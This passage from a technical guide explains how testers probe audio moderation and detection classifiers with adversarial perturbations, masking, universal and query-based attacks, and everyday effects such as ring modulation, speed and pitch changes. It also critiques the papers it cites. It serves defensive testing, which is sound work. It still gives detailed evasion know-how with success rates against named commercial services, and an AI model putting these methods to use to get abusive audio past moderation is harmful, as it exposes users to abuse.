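PGD searches for a change no larger than ε that flips the label. To get close to the smallest such change, the tester lowers ε after each success and raises it after each failure. The smallest change found is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because PGD may miss a smaller one that a better search would find. The tester can check the search by setting ε high enough for PGD to replace the recording entirely. If the attack still fails on some clips, the search is broken.

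The step that turns samples into a spectrogram is a common obstacle to gradient methods, because the gradient has to pass back through it. Alzantot and colleagues considered this impractical in 2018 and used a method without gradients instead. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues worked out the derivative of each preprocessing step and joined the steps to the network. Testers whose preprocessing runs in a separate program may have to rewrite it before any gradient method will work.

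### Trading loudness against success

PGD treats every change within the limit as equally good. The Carlini and Wagner method instead puts loudness into the quantity that the program minimises. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, the objective is

minimise ‖δ‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x* + δ), with ℓ = max(*Z*ᵧ − maxⱼ≠ᵧ *Z*ⱼ, −κ)

Here ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes, *Z*ᵧ is the raw score for the correct label, and maxⱼ≠ᵧ *Z*ⱼ is the highest raw score among the other labels. If the correct label, "abusive", has a raw score of 1.6 and "harmless" has 0, ℓ is 1.6. The program lowers ℓ by reducing the difference between the two scores. With κ at zero, ℓ stops falling once the scores are equal, and after that the program can improve the result only by making the change quieter. With a larger κ, the program continues until the wrong label's score is higher by κ, which produces a louder change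 that is less likely to fail after slight processing.

The constant *c* sets how much weight the program gives to changing the label relative to keeping the change quiet. Testers usually try several values, because the program leaves the recording almost untouched and the label correct if *c* is too small, and makes a louder change than necessary if *c* is too large.

Carlini and Wagner adapted this approach to speech recognition in *Audio Adversarial Examples*. They capped the loudness of the change and lowered the cap after each success until the program found no solution. They made DeepSpeech, a recogniser of that period, transcribe every recording as a phrase they chose. The changes averaged 31 decibels below the recording's peak, and 95% were between 15 and 45 decibels below it. Each one took about an hour to compute on a single graphics processor, or a few minutes when they computed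 ten at once. They could also make the recogniser output nothing, which would leave a transcript-based moderation system with no words to check.

Few people run DeepSpeech now. Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, ran all three methods on more recent classifiers. The table gives the success rates of their untargeted attacks, with the time per clip in brackets.

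| Task | FGSM | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which word was spoken | 9% (1.0 s) | 46% (2.5 s) | 78% (13 s) |
| Type of city sound, such as a siren | 45% (0.7 s) | 50% (1.2 s) | 95% (6 s) |
| Type of place, from background sound | 84% (1.9 s) | 92% (6.6 s) | 99.8% (39 s) |
| Whether two clips share a speaker | 9% (0.1 s) | 99.6% (2.0 s) | 99.95% (66 s) |

The Carlini and Wagner method also worked well for targeted attacks, reaching the chosen label for 66% to 97% of clips. Current classifiers are still vulnerable to an attacker who has access to their gradients.

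The comparison between methods is less reliable. Bhattacharya and colleagues set PGD's step equal to its whole limit. If the search starts from zero, each sample's change can then only be zero, the upper limit or the lower limit. This rules out small adjustments, so PGD would probably do better with a smaller step. Bhattacharya and colleagues also give no loudness figures, so the Carlini and Wagner changes may have succeeded more often because they were louder. The classifier that identifies places misclassified about 23% of unaltered clips, and they don't say whether they removed those clips before counting successes, as a tester starting from seed clips would.

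Their own method replaces the search with a second network that outputs a perturbation in a single pass, taking under 7 milliseconds. The perturbation alters the internal numbers of a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound and rebuilds it. In untargeted attacks, the method fooled the classifiers on at least 96% of clips. It is fast enough that a tester could cover a very large collection, although training the second network still requires the classifier's gradients. The method limits how much the codec's internal numbers change, rather than how much the sound changes, and the team ran no listening test. It is therefore unclear how many of the successful attacks left the clips intelligible to people and so count as failures of the classifier.

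### Hiding the change under louder sounds

A limit of ε treats all parts of a recording alike and ignores psychoacoustic masking. A loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, as described earlier, and also just before and after it. MP3 compression discards parts of a recording that are masked in this way, and an attack can add sound where masking will hide it.

For each short slice of time and each frequency band, the search first computes a masking threshold, the level below which the original recording would hide an added sound. A strong vowel raises the threshold around its own frequencies. During a pause, the threshold drops to the level of the quietest sound people can hear.

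Schönherr and colleagues took their thresholds from MP3's model of hearing and used them to scale the gradient. The program takes full steps where the change is well below the threshold, smaller steps as the change approaches it, and no steps once the change passes it. The team attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and measured how far its transcript differed from the phrase they wanted, so a lower error rate here means a better attack.

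| Allowance above the masking threshold | Error against the attacker's phrase | Audible excess |
|---|---|---|
| No masking limit | 2% | 10.1 dB |
| 40 dB | 11% | 6.5 dB |
| 20 dB | 36% | 5.5 dB |
| 0 dB | 138% | 3.1 dB |

The attack worked most reliably when the change was most audible, and most attempts failed when the change was held to the threshold itself. Changes were easier to hide in music than in speech. With a 20-decibel allowance, fitting the planted phrase to the rhythm of the original recording cut the error from 64% to 36% and also made the change quieter.

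Qin and colleagues avoided much of this trade-off by splitting the search into two stages. The first stage is ordinary PGD, which finds a fairly quiet change that works. The second drops the limit on individual samples and adds a penalty for any energy above the masking threshold:

total loss = loss for the target phrase + α · (average excess over the threshold)

The program raises α whenever the attack is working, to make the change harder to hear, and lowers it when the attack stops working. The researchers tried to combine the two aims from the start, but a large change was then very hard to push below the threshold. With two stages, they got Lingvo, a neural speech recogniser from Google, to output the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings they tried. The listeners described earlier found the altered recordings hardly noisier than clean speech.

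Newer attacks still use this penalty. Masking is often unnecessary work when testing abuse detection, because the changed clip must keep its correct label but the change doesn't have to go unnoticed. Masking mainly helps keep the words clear when the search has to add a lot of power.

### One change for many recordings

All of these searches start from a complete recording, which isn't available during live speech because the classifier receives the start of a sentence before the speaker finishes it. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is a single fixed sound, computed in advance, that causes errors when added to almost any recording.

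*Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* (Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways to compute a single sound that fools a classifier when added to many different clips. The greedy method goes through a set of training clips one at a time. If the current perturbation doesn't already fool the classifier on a clip, the program finds the smallest addition that would and adds it to the total. The penalty method applies an objective like Carlini and Wagner's to batches of clips to look for one quiet sound that works on all of them.

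The greedy and penalty methods fooled classifiers equally often on the clips used to build the perturbation, but the penalty method did better on new clips. For one classifier of city sounds, both methods succeeded on about 90% of the training clips, but on unseen clips the greedy method succeeded on only 41% and the penalty method on 88%. Testers should therefore measure a universal perturbation only on clips that weren't used to build it. Across the five sound classifiers and one word classifier, the penalty method succeeded on 83% to 97% of unseen clips at an average SNR of about 19 to 30 decibels. A perturbation built from a single training clip fooled one classifier about 70% of the time.

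Those were mostly small networks that worked directly on the samples. The effect is weaker on a current speech recogniser. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) altered a three-second stretch of each recording at an SNR of 20 decibels and measured the word error rate of wav2vec 2.0 over the whole recording. A universal perturbation raised the error rate from 2% to between 10% and 19%, depending on where in the sentence the stretch fell. White noise at the same SNR changed it by at most 0.2 percentage points.

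Xie and colleagues also built an attack for live speech. It takes the first few seconds of speech, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation to suit them. At best this raised the error rate to 35.6%, assuming the perturbation was ready instantly, but the system took 0.6 seconds on average to produce one. With a delay of half a second or a full second, the error rate was between 11% and 21%, and the language model's predictions sometimes made no difference or made the attack less effective.

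In 11 of their 12 settings, the live attack did more damage than PGD, although PGD had the whole recording and the model's gradients. PGD probably stopped well short of the best available change, since both attacks had the same three seconds and the same SNR to work with, and PGD could in principle have found any change that the live attack produced. The team instead attributes the result to the predicted words making up for the missing audio. A tester who had run only PGD would have judged this recogniser considerably more robust than it is.

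### Searching with queries alone

A tester may have no gradients, for example when a supplier provides only the classifier's outputs. Alzantot and colleagues showed in 2018 that a genetic algorithm can work without them. Their program makes copies of the recording, adds different faint noise to each, and sends them to the classifier. Copies that score higher for the target word are more likely to become parents of the next group. Each new copy mixes samples from two parents and then receives a little more random noise. The program repeats this until the classifier outputs the target word or 500 rounds have passed.

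One search method was tested on a small network that recognised ten spoken commands. For each of 500 recordings, it tried to make the network output each of the nine other words. It succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds. The added noise affected only the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, which keeps it at least 42 decibels below full scale, and listeners still chose the original word for 89% of the successful clips. The method succeeded every time when it only had to make the network output any wrong word.

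The method depends on the classifier returning scores. If a service returns only "flagged" or "not flagged", all the copies that fail to flip the output get the same result, so the program has no basis for choosing which ones to keep. A tester working for the operator should therefore ask for the scores, even if customers never see them.

*I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) describes a more recent tool, FreqReX, that needs only the label and a score and gives some idea of which parts of a sound the classifier relies on. It works on a recording's frequencies rather than its samples. A Fourier transform represents the recording as a sum of steady tones, each with its own strength and timing. A 30-second music clip has about 240,000 of them.

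FreqReX removes groups of these tones, checks whether the label survives, and splits the groups that matter into smaller ones. This ranks the tones by their importance to the label. To attack the classifier, the program changes the strength of the most important tone by the largest amount allowed. If the label doesn't flip, the program also changes the next tone in the ranking, and so on, up to 1,000 tones. It then looks for the smallest change to those tones that still flips the label.

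Kelly and Chockler tried this search on five classifiers of musical genre and three of emotion in singing, all publicly available. Their headline figure comes from the most vulnerable genre classifier, where changing one frequency flips the label 58% of the time.

| Classifier | Flips with up to 1,000 frequencies | Flips with one frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Genre, five models | 48% to 82% | 18% to 58% |
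| Emotion, three models | 75% to 99% | 9% to 79% |

It is also unclear what the last column is a percentage of. The table's caption refers to all correctly classified clips, while the text refers only to successful attacks. If the text is right, the lowest genre figure would be about 9% of all clips rather than 18%.

This method limits the number of tones but not their loudness, so a change to only one frequency in 240,000 could still be very noticeable if it is a strong tone that lasts for 30 seconds. Kelly and Chockler also made a version that changes a tone only during short slices of the clip, and they describe some of its results as inaudible. Many of the changes disappeared when they saved the clip as an ordinary WAV file, because saving rounded each sample to a whole number. Those changes survived only when the program passed its unrounded numbers straight to the model.

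That matters a great deal for voice chat, where no user can send unrounded numbers. A tester should save every altered clip in the format that the service receives, load it again, and count it only if the classifier still gets it wrong. The ranking of frequencies is useful even when the attack no longer works after this step. When Kelly and Chockler kept only the tones needed for each clip to be labelled "classical" and added 99 of the results together, three of the five classifiers still labelled the combined signal classical, although to a person it didn't sound like music of any particular genre. A classifier that gives such a signal that label probably relies on something other than what a listener would use.

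### Borrowing a similar model

Someone who has neither the target model's gradients nor unlimited queries to it can compute the change on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. This works best if the two models represent sound in similar ways. Xie and colleagues trained their live attack on wav2vec 2.0 and then tried it on two other recognisers. On HuBERT, which has a similar design, it raised the word error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%. On a small version of Whisper, whose design and training are quite different, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal level.

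Zhang and colleagues got much wider transfer by attacking several models at once. T-SemAttack, whose listening test appears in the previous section, uses PGD to make the internal representation of the changed recording as unlike the original's as possible, without aiming for a particular wrong transcript. It does this for HuBERT, Whisper and a third speech encoder together. A change that works on all three is more likely to exploit something that other models share.

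The damage grows as the signal passes through the network. In HuBERT, the similarity between the original and changed recordings was 0.88 at the input, where 1 means identical, but only 0.08 at the last layer. The effect on unseen systems varied widely. The word error rate of Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model, rose from 3% to 97% on one collection of English speech, while that of one commercial recogniser rose only from 1% to 6% on Chinese speech.

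These are transcription results, but Zhang and colleagues also tested a task closer to classification, in which a small language model, connected to several speech encoders in turn, had to identify the intention behind a spoken command. With StableToken, an encoder designed to withstand noise, the model scored 96.7 on clean speech, 95.4 with random noise and 35.0 under the attack. Adding other kinds of input does not necessarily protect a model from altered audio. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of models that combine three kinds of input, reports that changes to the audio alone cut accuracy on audio-visual questions from 95.6% to 3.9%.

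Transfer mainly helps a tester estimate what an outsider could do. If the operator's classifier was built from a public speech model, the obvious attacks to try are those computed on that model. But a low success rate is weak evidence of safety. Xie and colleagues would have concluded that Whisper was nearly immune if they had tried only their own attack.

### What survives a loudspeaker

A computed change works because thousands of small adjustments line up with the model's gradient, and playing it aloud disturbs that alignment. The microphone picks up the direct sound and then hundreds of fainter copies that have bounced off walls and furniture. Engineers describe a room by its impulse response *h*, the pattern of echoes that a single click would produce. The microphone then records

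*x*ₕ(*n*) = Σₘ *x*(*m*) · *h*(*n* − *m*)

so each recorded sample is a weighted sum of many earlier ones. Even a simple delay can be enough to ruin an attack. When Zhang and colleagues shifted their perturbation in time relative to the speech, without changing its power, HuBERT's word error rate dropped from 193% to 14%.

Qin and colleagues saw the same thing in simulated rooms, where both their masked attack and Carlini and Wagner's failed every time. They then built the rooms into the search. At each step the program picks a room at random, computes how the recording would sound there, and follows the gradient for that version. Over many steps, this favours changes that work in most rooms:

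minimise the average over rooms *r* of *J*(*r*(*x* + δ), *t*), with no sample changed by more than ε

In 100 new simulated rooms, 63% to 65% of the resulting clips produced the exact target sentence. Adding the masking penalty reduced this to about 50%. Qin and colleagues state that these clips did not yet fully work when played through a real loudspeaker.

*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) produced attacks that worked when played in real rooms. Its simulator draws ten numbers at random for each room: the room's three dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long echoes take to die away. Earlier attacks had needed recordings from the target room or a chamber that absorbs echoes. The *Imperio* attacks worked in several rooms that the program had no information about, at distances of metres and even with no direct path between the loudspeaker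 and the microphone. Attacks made using simulated rooms were also more robust than those made using measured rooms, perhaps because the simulator could supply many more rooms.

This result isn't a success rate for ordinary use, for two reasons. The team had full access to Kaldi and assumed an attacker who computes a batch of candidates and plays only the most robust ones. They were also trying to plant a whole sentence in the output of a 2019 speech recogniser. Making a classifier miss an insult only requires pushing one score below a threshold, which should be easier, but this evidence doesn't show how much easier.

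Whether the test needs a loudspeaker depends on where the change would enter the audio. A sound played near the microphone has to travel through the room. Mixing the sound in with software on the same computer avoids the room, but the sound still passes through any noise reduction and compression the chat service applies. Some attacks become much weaker under such processing but still work. When Zhang and colleagues converted T-SemAttack's clips to a different sampling rate and back, one recogniser's word error rate fell from 104% to 56%. The tester should therefore run the altered clips through the service's own processing, and add simulated rooms to the search only when someone could plausibly play the sound aloud.

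## Collect and reproduce the changes that users make

Someone who wants to get a recording past a classifier can use a voice changer, slightly mispronounce a word or speed up a song. The searches in the previous section would rarely produce such changes, because they look for the smallest change that works, while a voice changer alters nearly everything about the sound. Testers therefore have to find out what users do and make the same changes to clips that the classifier already labels correctly.

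*Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents MTAM, a framework for testing voice moderation. MTAM turns the tricks found in clips that people posted online into a list of repeatable changes, then tests moderation systems with those changes.

### Two thousand clips from four platforms

The team collected 2,000 altered clips from YouTube, TikTok, the Chinese video site Bilibili and the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Twenty annotators, all proficient in English and Chinese, listened independently and judged whether each clip was harmful, whether someone had altered it to get past moderation and, if so, how. The team used the most common answer to each question.

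In the end 1,603 clips passed verification, with similar numbers from each of the four platforms, and 54% were in English. They included vlogs, pranks, and gaming and sports commentary, in live streams and voice messages as well as finished videos. Wang and colleagues then listened to the harmful altered clips and grouped the methods used to alter them.

The annotators judged from the sound alone why someone had altered a clip. The paper doesn't report asking the people who posted the clips, or checking whether a platform had removed an earlier version. A squeaky voice in a prank video could be meant to evade a filter or to be funny, and it would sound the same either way. Agreement among the annotators therefore shows that a clip sounds like evasion, but doesn't establish that someone altered it for that reason.

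The collection also can't show how common each trick is, since the paper gives no counts by method. Clips that are still online have survived whatever moderation the platform applied, so a collection like this probably overrepresents tricks that work. The origin of the clips is also uncertain. The section on the pilot study attributes them to real users of the four platforms, but the paper's list of contributions says that some were text messages converted to speech by software, and those would not show how people alter sound.

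### Turning tricks into repeatable tests

Metamorphic testing is a way to check a program without knowing the right answer for every input. The tester states how the outputs for two related inputs should compare, and this statement is a metamorphic relation. For example, someone testing a sine function may not know the sine of 1.2, but can check that the function returns the same number for π − 1.2. For a classifier *f* and a label-preserving perturbation *T*, the relation is

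*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

The tester applies a change that shouldn't alter a clip's correct label, then checks that the classifier's output stays the same. If the output changes, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of the two clips, and nobody has had to label the new one. This only works if the change really does preserve the label, so listeners still need to check a sample of the changed clips.

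Wang and colleagues drew up 14 relations from the pilot study and earlier research, in three groups:

- Five basic signal changes each alter one property of the sound: its speed, its pitch, its volume, its position between the left and right channels, or the presence of extra sound such as noise or repeated snippets.
- Seven compound effects combine these. Compression here means narrowing the gap between loud and quiet passages, not shrinking the file. Bass boost strengthens low frequencies, tremolo makes the voice tremble, and distortion clips the loudest peaks and adds new tones. Echo and reverb add delayed copies of the sound, and ring modulation multiplies the recording by a steady tone.
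- Two changes affect how the words are spoken. One replaces a word with something that sounds similar, such as "sheet" for a swear word. The other breaks up an offensive phrase with pauses and repeated syllables, as if the speaker were stammering.

Ring modulation did the most damage in the tests, and a little trigonometry shows why it is so disruptive. If a voice has a component at frequency *v* and the steady tone has frequency *m*, multiplying them gives

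sin(2π*vt*) · sin(2π*mt*) = ½ cos(2π(*v* − *m*)*t*) − ½ cos(2π(*v* + *m*)*t*)

Ring modulation at frequency *m* replaces a component at frequency *v* with two weaker ones, at *v* − *m* and *v* + *m*. The components of an ordinary vowel are whole-number multiples of a single base frequency, but after ring modulation they generally aren't, which makes the voice sound metallic. On a spectrogram, each of the vowel's horizontal bands splits into two at new positions, but the rhythm of the speech remains.

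The sound-alike relation covers both deliberate substitutions and accents, which a tester should separate. The team's retraining data includes Indian and Singaporean English, but a person with a Singaporean accent isn't evading anything. A service that misses abuse in that accent needs more varied training speech, while one that accepts "sheet" needs to make better use of context.

### Error rates on six systems

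The team made the test clips by having a speech synthesiser read out harmful sentences from collections of online comments, sexual chat, Chinese novels and spam messages, rather than taking clips from the pilot study. For each system and category of harm, they started with 100 clips and used as seeds only those that the system flagged in their original form, which left between 33 and 99.

This step excludes clips that a classifier misses even when they are unaltered. Tencent's service flagged only 33 of the 100 spam clips. If the other 67 had stayed in the test, even an effect that did nothing would have had an error finding rate of 67%.

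Wang and colleagues tested five commercial services and one research model. The first column of figures below gives the rates reported in their text. The other two columns, taken from their full results table, give the plain average over all effects and categories, and the highest rate for any one effect in any one category.

| System | Language | Reported rate | Plain average | Highest single rate |
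|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gladia | English | 38.6% | 34.8% | 96.7% |
| AssemblyAI | English | 18.3% | 16.0% | 75.8% |
| Baidu | Chinese | 35.1% | 34.9% | 100% |
| Nextdata | Chinese | 16.7% | 15.4% | 96.9% |
| Tencent | Chinese | 51.1% | 46.1% | 100% |
| Research model | English | 45.7% or 49.3% | 41.7% | 100% |

The paper's abstract presents the rates for the five services as maxima, using "up to", but the results section calls the same rates averages. The full table supports the results section, since the plain averages are within about five percentage points of the reported rates and the maxima are far higher. A reader who saw only the abstract would think that no effect got more than about half of the clips past any service. The two sections also give different rates for the research model, 45.7% in the abstract and 49.3% in the results.

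The number of relations also varies, from 14 in the abstract and the description of the method to 13 in the results table, which has no row for volume, and 11 in the conclusion. The results section lists 82.5% among the highest rates on commercial products, but that figure isn't in the results table. It may be left over from *MTTM* (2023), an earlier, similar framework for written messages, whose abstract gives 82.5% as the highest rate for Huawei's text moderation. None of this undermines the main finding that simple effects often work, but the full table is a better basis for comparing another system with these services.

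Even a correct average can mislead if the classifier missed many of the original clips. Averaged over the effects, Nextdata missed about 14% of its altered spam seeds and 19% of its altered insult seeds, so it looks more robust on spam. But it had flagged only 48 of the 100 original spam clips, compared with 96 of the 100 original insults. If the clips it first missed stay missed after alteration, it would catch about 41 of 100 altered spam clips and 78 of 100 altered insults.

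The average also depends on which effects are on the list. Removing ring modulation would cut one service's average from 15.4% to 9.6%, and adding a few harmless effects would lower it too. Users also don't choose effects at random, because they copy whatever seems to work. The rates for individual effects are therefore more useful than the average.

### Which effects worked

The table shows each effect's average error finding rate over the 12 combinations of the five services and their categories of harm, followed by the lowest and highest rates.

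| Change | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ring modulation | 80% | 44% to 100% |
| Bass boost | 42% | 3% to 97% |
| Sound-alike words and accents | 35% | 13% to 91% |
| Tremolo | 35% | 8% to 88% |
| Echo | 33% | 3% to 69% |
| Distortion | 33% | 0% to 100% |
| Reverb | 31% | 3% to 92% |
| Speed | 22% | 1% to 50% |
| Pauses and repetition (Chinese only) | 21% | 0% to 46% |
| Pitch | 15% | 1% to 62% |
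| Added noise | 12% | 0% to 38% |
| Left-right position | 10% | 0% to 51% |
| Compression | 2% | 0% to 9% |

Ring modulation worked on nearly every system, while compression worked on almost none. Listeners rated a sample of the altered clips as still clearly harmful, but the paper gives one average for all the effects, so the ring-modulated clips may have been harder to understand than the rest.

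Some of the other averages combine very uneven results. One service missed 98% to 100% of distorted clips in all three categories, while no other service missed more than 23%. It is worth checking for mundane causes before attributing a gap this large to the model. The service might have failed to process the file, and the test might have counted an empty reply as "harmless". Moving the voice to one side had no effect on most services but made one misclassify 19% to 51% of clips, which could happen if that service reads only one of the two channels.

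Wang and colleagues infer from the responses they got that most services transcribe the speech and then check the text, although the companies haven't published their designs. The pattern of results partly fits this design. Compression leaves the arrangement of frequencies over time almost intact, so a speech recogniser should still get the words right. Ring modulation scrambles that arrangement, so the recogniser probably writes down the wrong words or none. With sound-alike words, the recogniser may correctly write "sheet", which the text filter then allows.

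However, the research model also missed 59% of ring-modulated insults and 99% of ring-modulated sexual clips. This model seems to be Roblox's open classifier, which works directly from the sound. According to the abstract, the team retrained the model it had tested, and Roblox's classifier is the one it retrained. If they are the same model, ring modulation defeats both designs, and transcription can't be the whole explanation.

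The two designs differ more on speed and pitch. Changing the speed fooled the two English services on 1% to 4% of clips, but fooled the research model on 54% of insults and 97% of sexual clips. Changing the pitch also fooled the services on 1% to 4% of clips, and fooled the model on 40% of insults and 75% of sexual clips. A speech recogniser has to output the same word whether a child says it quickly or an old man says it slowly, so its training pushes it to ignore differences in speed and pitch. Those differences can help a classifier that uses tone. Transcribing first doesn't guarantee this advantage, though, since changing the speed fooled two of the three Chinese services on 36% to 50% of clips.

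Nobody can tell from verdicts alone whether the recogniser or the text filter failed, so a tester who works for the operator should save the transcript of every failed clip. The recogniser needs work if the transcript is wrong, and the text filter needs work if it is right.

### What synthetic speech leaves out

A speech synthesiser produces clear speech from one voice at a time, with no background noise. Real abuse may come from someone shouting over a game into a cheap microphone, and a smaller change is probably enough to cause an error when a clip is already hard to transcribe. That would make real error rates higher than MTAM's. However, the team chose the strength of each effect by grid search without stating what the search optimised. If it favoured values that caused errors, MTAM's rates could be too high for the effects that people actually use.

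The tests cover only English and Chinese. The team tested only the Chinese services on spam. It also limited the pause and repetition tests to Chinese, because it found these changes hard to produce at scale in English.

Some of the seed sets also seem smaller than the paper reports. All but one of the percentages in Tencent's spam column are multiples of one thirteenth (such as 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.2%), which suggests that the team tested 13 clips for most effects instead of the 33 listed as seeds. With 13 clips, each clip moves the rate by 7.7 points, and even 13 failures out of 13 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 75%. The Nextdata results for sexual content fit 30 clips, although the paper lists 97 seeds.

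A tester can avoid some of these problems by asking a few dozen people to record each sentence twice, once plainly and once in the way that users disguise it. The plain version serves as the seed. Synthetic speech is still useful for covering many sentences with little effort, as long as the tester reports results for synthetic and human recordings separately.

### Evidence of intent

People's behavior after a filter blocks them is better evidence of their motives than the sound of a clip. Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, studied this behavior in written chat. They recorded the public chat window in four Roblox games and extracted about two million messages from the video. Roblox replaces blocked words with hash signs, so the recordings show when the filter acted. The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages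 the filter had repeatedly masked.

One of these users asked whether the others had a particular app, and the filter masked its name. The user tried an abbreviation, complained about the masking, and then gave the name in pieces over three messages. The last message was only two letters long, and a reader would need the earlier messages to understand its purpose.

Several of the methods in this study have spoken counterparts. Splitting a word over several messages resembles pausing in the middle of it, and altered spelling resembles mispronunciation. Kaushik and colleagues chose users with many masked messages, so their study shows what determined users do but doesn't measure how common these methods are.

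An operator could apply the same method to voice. After the classifier flags a clip, the operator would keep the next minute of audio from the same speaker, and a reviewer would check whether the speaker tried to say the same thing in another way. If so, the flagged clip can serve as the seed, and the retry is a real evasion in the same voice. This works only if speakers find out that they were flagged, since otherwise they have no reason to try again. The operator would also have to store people's conversations. Kaushik and colleagues worked out their procedure with an ethics board and removed usernames and personal details before the analysis.

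Recordings from an unmoderated service are a poor substitute. *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification* (Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos, 2020) makes this point about written comments. Its datasets came from places with no toxicity filter, so commenters had no incentive to disguise anything, and their misspellings were mostly ordinary ones.

### Do people disguise their speech?

There is less direct evidence about speech than about writing. For *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators about "algospeak", or altering words to avoid automatic moderation. Most of the examples are written, such as "seggs" for "sex", but some creators moved to emojis and gestures because they thought the platform could still read the altered words. A few also changed what they said aloud. One sex educator whispered certain words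 after noticing that moderation seemed to pick them up.

These creators described their videos as harmless and said they were avoiding unfair removals. Their clips belong in a test set with the label "harmless". A classifier that lets a whispered anatomy lesson through is correct, and the unaltered version is the one to check for a false alarm.

People alter whatever they think the filter checks. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, analysed 200,913 Chinese videos that retell the plots of films. Around 80% of the creators altered words in the captions, for instance by replacing a Chinese character with Latin letters, while the narrator still said the original words. Zhao argues that creators' beliefs about moderation influence this behaviour more than moderation itself. Spoken evasion may therefore be uncommon now on platforms where people think the filter checks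 only text, but it could spread quickly if they change their minds.

In *Winning the toxicity arms race*, Pappas argues that evasion can't work in voice chat, because a player who mispronounces an insult or pauses in the middle of it becomes harder for people to understand. Pappas runs Modulate, which sells a voice moderation system called ToxMod, and says that a few players test the system whenever it arrives in a new game, and it catches them. But a company can count only the attempts it notices. The argument also doesn't cover voice changers, which let a player speak normally. In addition, MTAM's sound-alike words got past the commercial services about a third of the time.

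Pappas is right that disguise involves a trade-off. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) formalise it for written text in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, because the more someone alters a message, the harder it is both to detect and to understand. They define a point at which further alteration still helps evade detection but leaves most readers unable to understand the message. A tester can look for that point in speech by making a change stronger in steps and playing each version to listeners. The last version that most of them still understand is the strongest one worth testing.

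### Sped-up songs

Music provides far more examples of altered audio than voice chat does. Copyright matching is a form of audio classification in which each category is a known song, and a sped-up copy still belongs to the same category. Mills (2024) reports in *The state of modified audio* that 38% of the songs the company Pex identified on TikTok in 2023 had an altered speed or pitch, up from 25% in 2022.

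Pex, which sells software for finding such copies, counts any change of at least 1% in speed or one cent in pitch. A cent is a hundredth of a semitone, which is too little for people to notice. The figure therefore shows how much altered music there is, but not why people altered it.

Some of these changes may be meant to evade detection. Universal Music and two other companies sued the distributor Believe for at least $500 million over unauthorised copies, many of them sped up or remixed. MusicRadar's *A company built on industrial-scale copyright infringement* reports their allegations that slight alterations had helped the copies escape detection and that some tracks carried misspelled versions of famous artists' names. Taste is unlikely to explain the misspellings. Believe denied infringing copyright. Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe* (2026)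 reports that the parties agreed to end the case in April 2026, so the allegations remain unproven. TikTok's distribution service announced new technology to intercept manipulated audio in the same week, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged ‘industrial-scale’ copyright infringement*.

People make many of these changes because they like the sound. WBUR's *Songs are speeding up, and social media is the reason* (2024) traces sped-up songs back to the 1990s and early 2000s and the Norwegian duo Nightcore. It notes that artists now release sped-up versions of their own songs, which they have no reason to hide from the rights holder. Pex's figures also suggest that altering a song usually fails to disguise it. Its *Modified audio spotlight* estimates that most identification tools would miss about 100,000 (13%) of the 783,305 altered copies Pex had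 found of some popular songs.

A classifier that fails to recognise a sped-up song has failed whether the uploader wanted to avoid paying royalties or just liked the faster version. The motive matters after developers fix the classifier, because only people trying to avoid detection will look for a change that the fixed version misses. For each collected clip, testers should therefore record what evidence there is for the motive, such as a retry after a block, the creator's own account or only an annotator's impression.

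Comparing harmful clips with harmless ones gives a rough idea of why users across a service alter their audio. Suppose 4% of harmless voice clips and 12% of abusive ones contain a pitch-shifted voice. Players' ordinary liking for funny voices would account for about 4 of those 12 points, and evasion for at most 8. Some of the 8 may come from people who want to hide their voice from the strangers they insult rather than from the classifier. The abusive clips have to be found by people listening to a random sample of the chat, because clips that the classifier flagged would leave out every evasion that worked.

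## Search combinations of everyday audio processing

A voice message recorded in a kitchen picks up the room's echo. The phone then evens out the volume and compresses the file, and the app that receives it may compress it again. A tester can search for the sequence of such ordinary steps that changes a classifier's output the most. The search uses the model's outputs, as a computed attack does, but phones and editing programs already perform every step in the resulting sequence, so the same sequence could also occur by accident.

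Most of the evidence concerns detectors of synthetic speech. In June 2026 Resemble AI published an automated search of this kind, which it runs against its own detector. *Proteus* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed, 2026) describes how the search works and what one run found.

### How Proteus searches

Proteus has a library of 35 types of transformation in 11 categories, including compression formats, noise, reverberation, filters, background music and simulated internet calls. Most types come in several fixed settings, which makes about 110 variants. A chain is a sequence of variants applied one after another. For each clip there are roughly 12,000 possible chains of two steps and 1.3 million of three, so the program builds them up level by level:

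1. Apply every variant to each clip separately.
2. Discard any result that fails a quality check.
3. Send the rest to the detector and rank them by how far the score moved, in either direction.
4. Keep the highest-ranked chains, add one more step to each in every compatible way, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when longer chains no longer move the score much further.

The quality check has two parts. Whisper transcribes the clip before and after the change, and the word error rate between the two transcripts must be below 0.15, which allows at most one wrong word in an eight-word sentence. Another model compares the voices, and their similarity must be above 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match. No listeners heard the clips, and speech recognition is an imperfect measure of intelligibility, as explained earlier.

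The search is selective because it keeps only the top chains, although the paper calls it exhaustive. The run tried 17,405 chains on eight clips, or about 2,200 per clip, which is less than a fifth of the possible two-step chains. The search could easily miss a damaging pair whose first step does little by itself.

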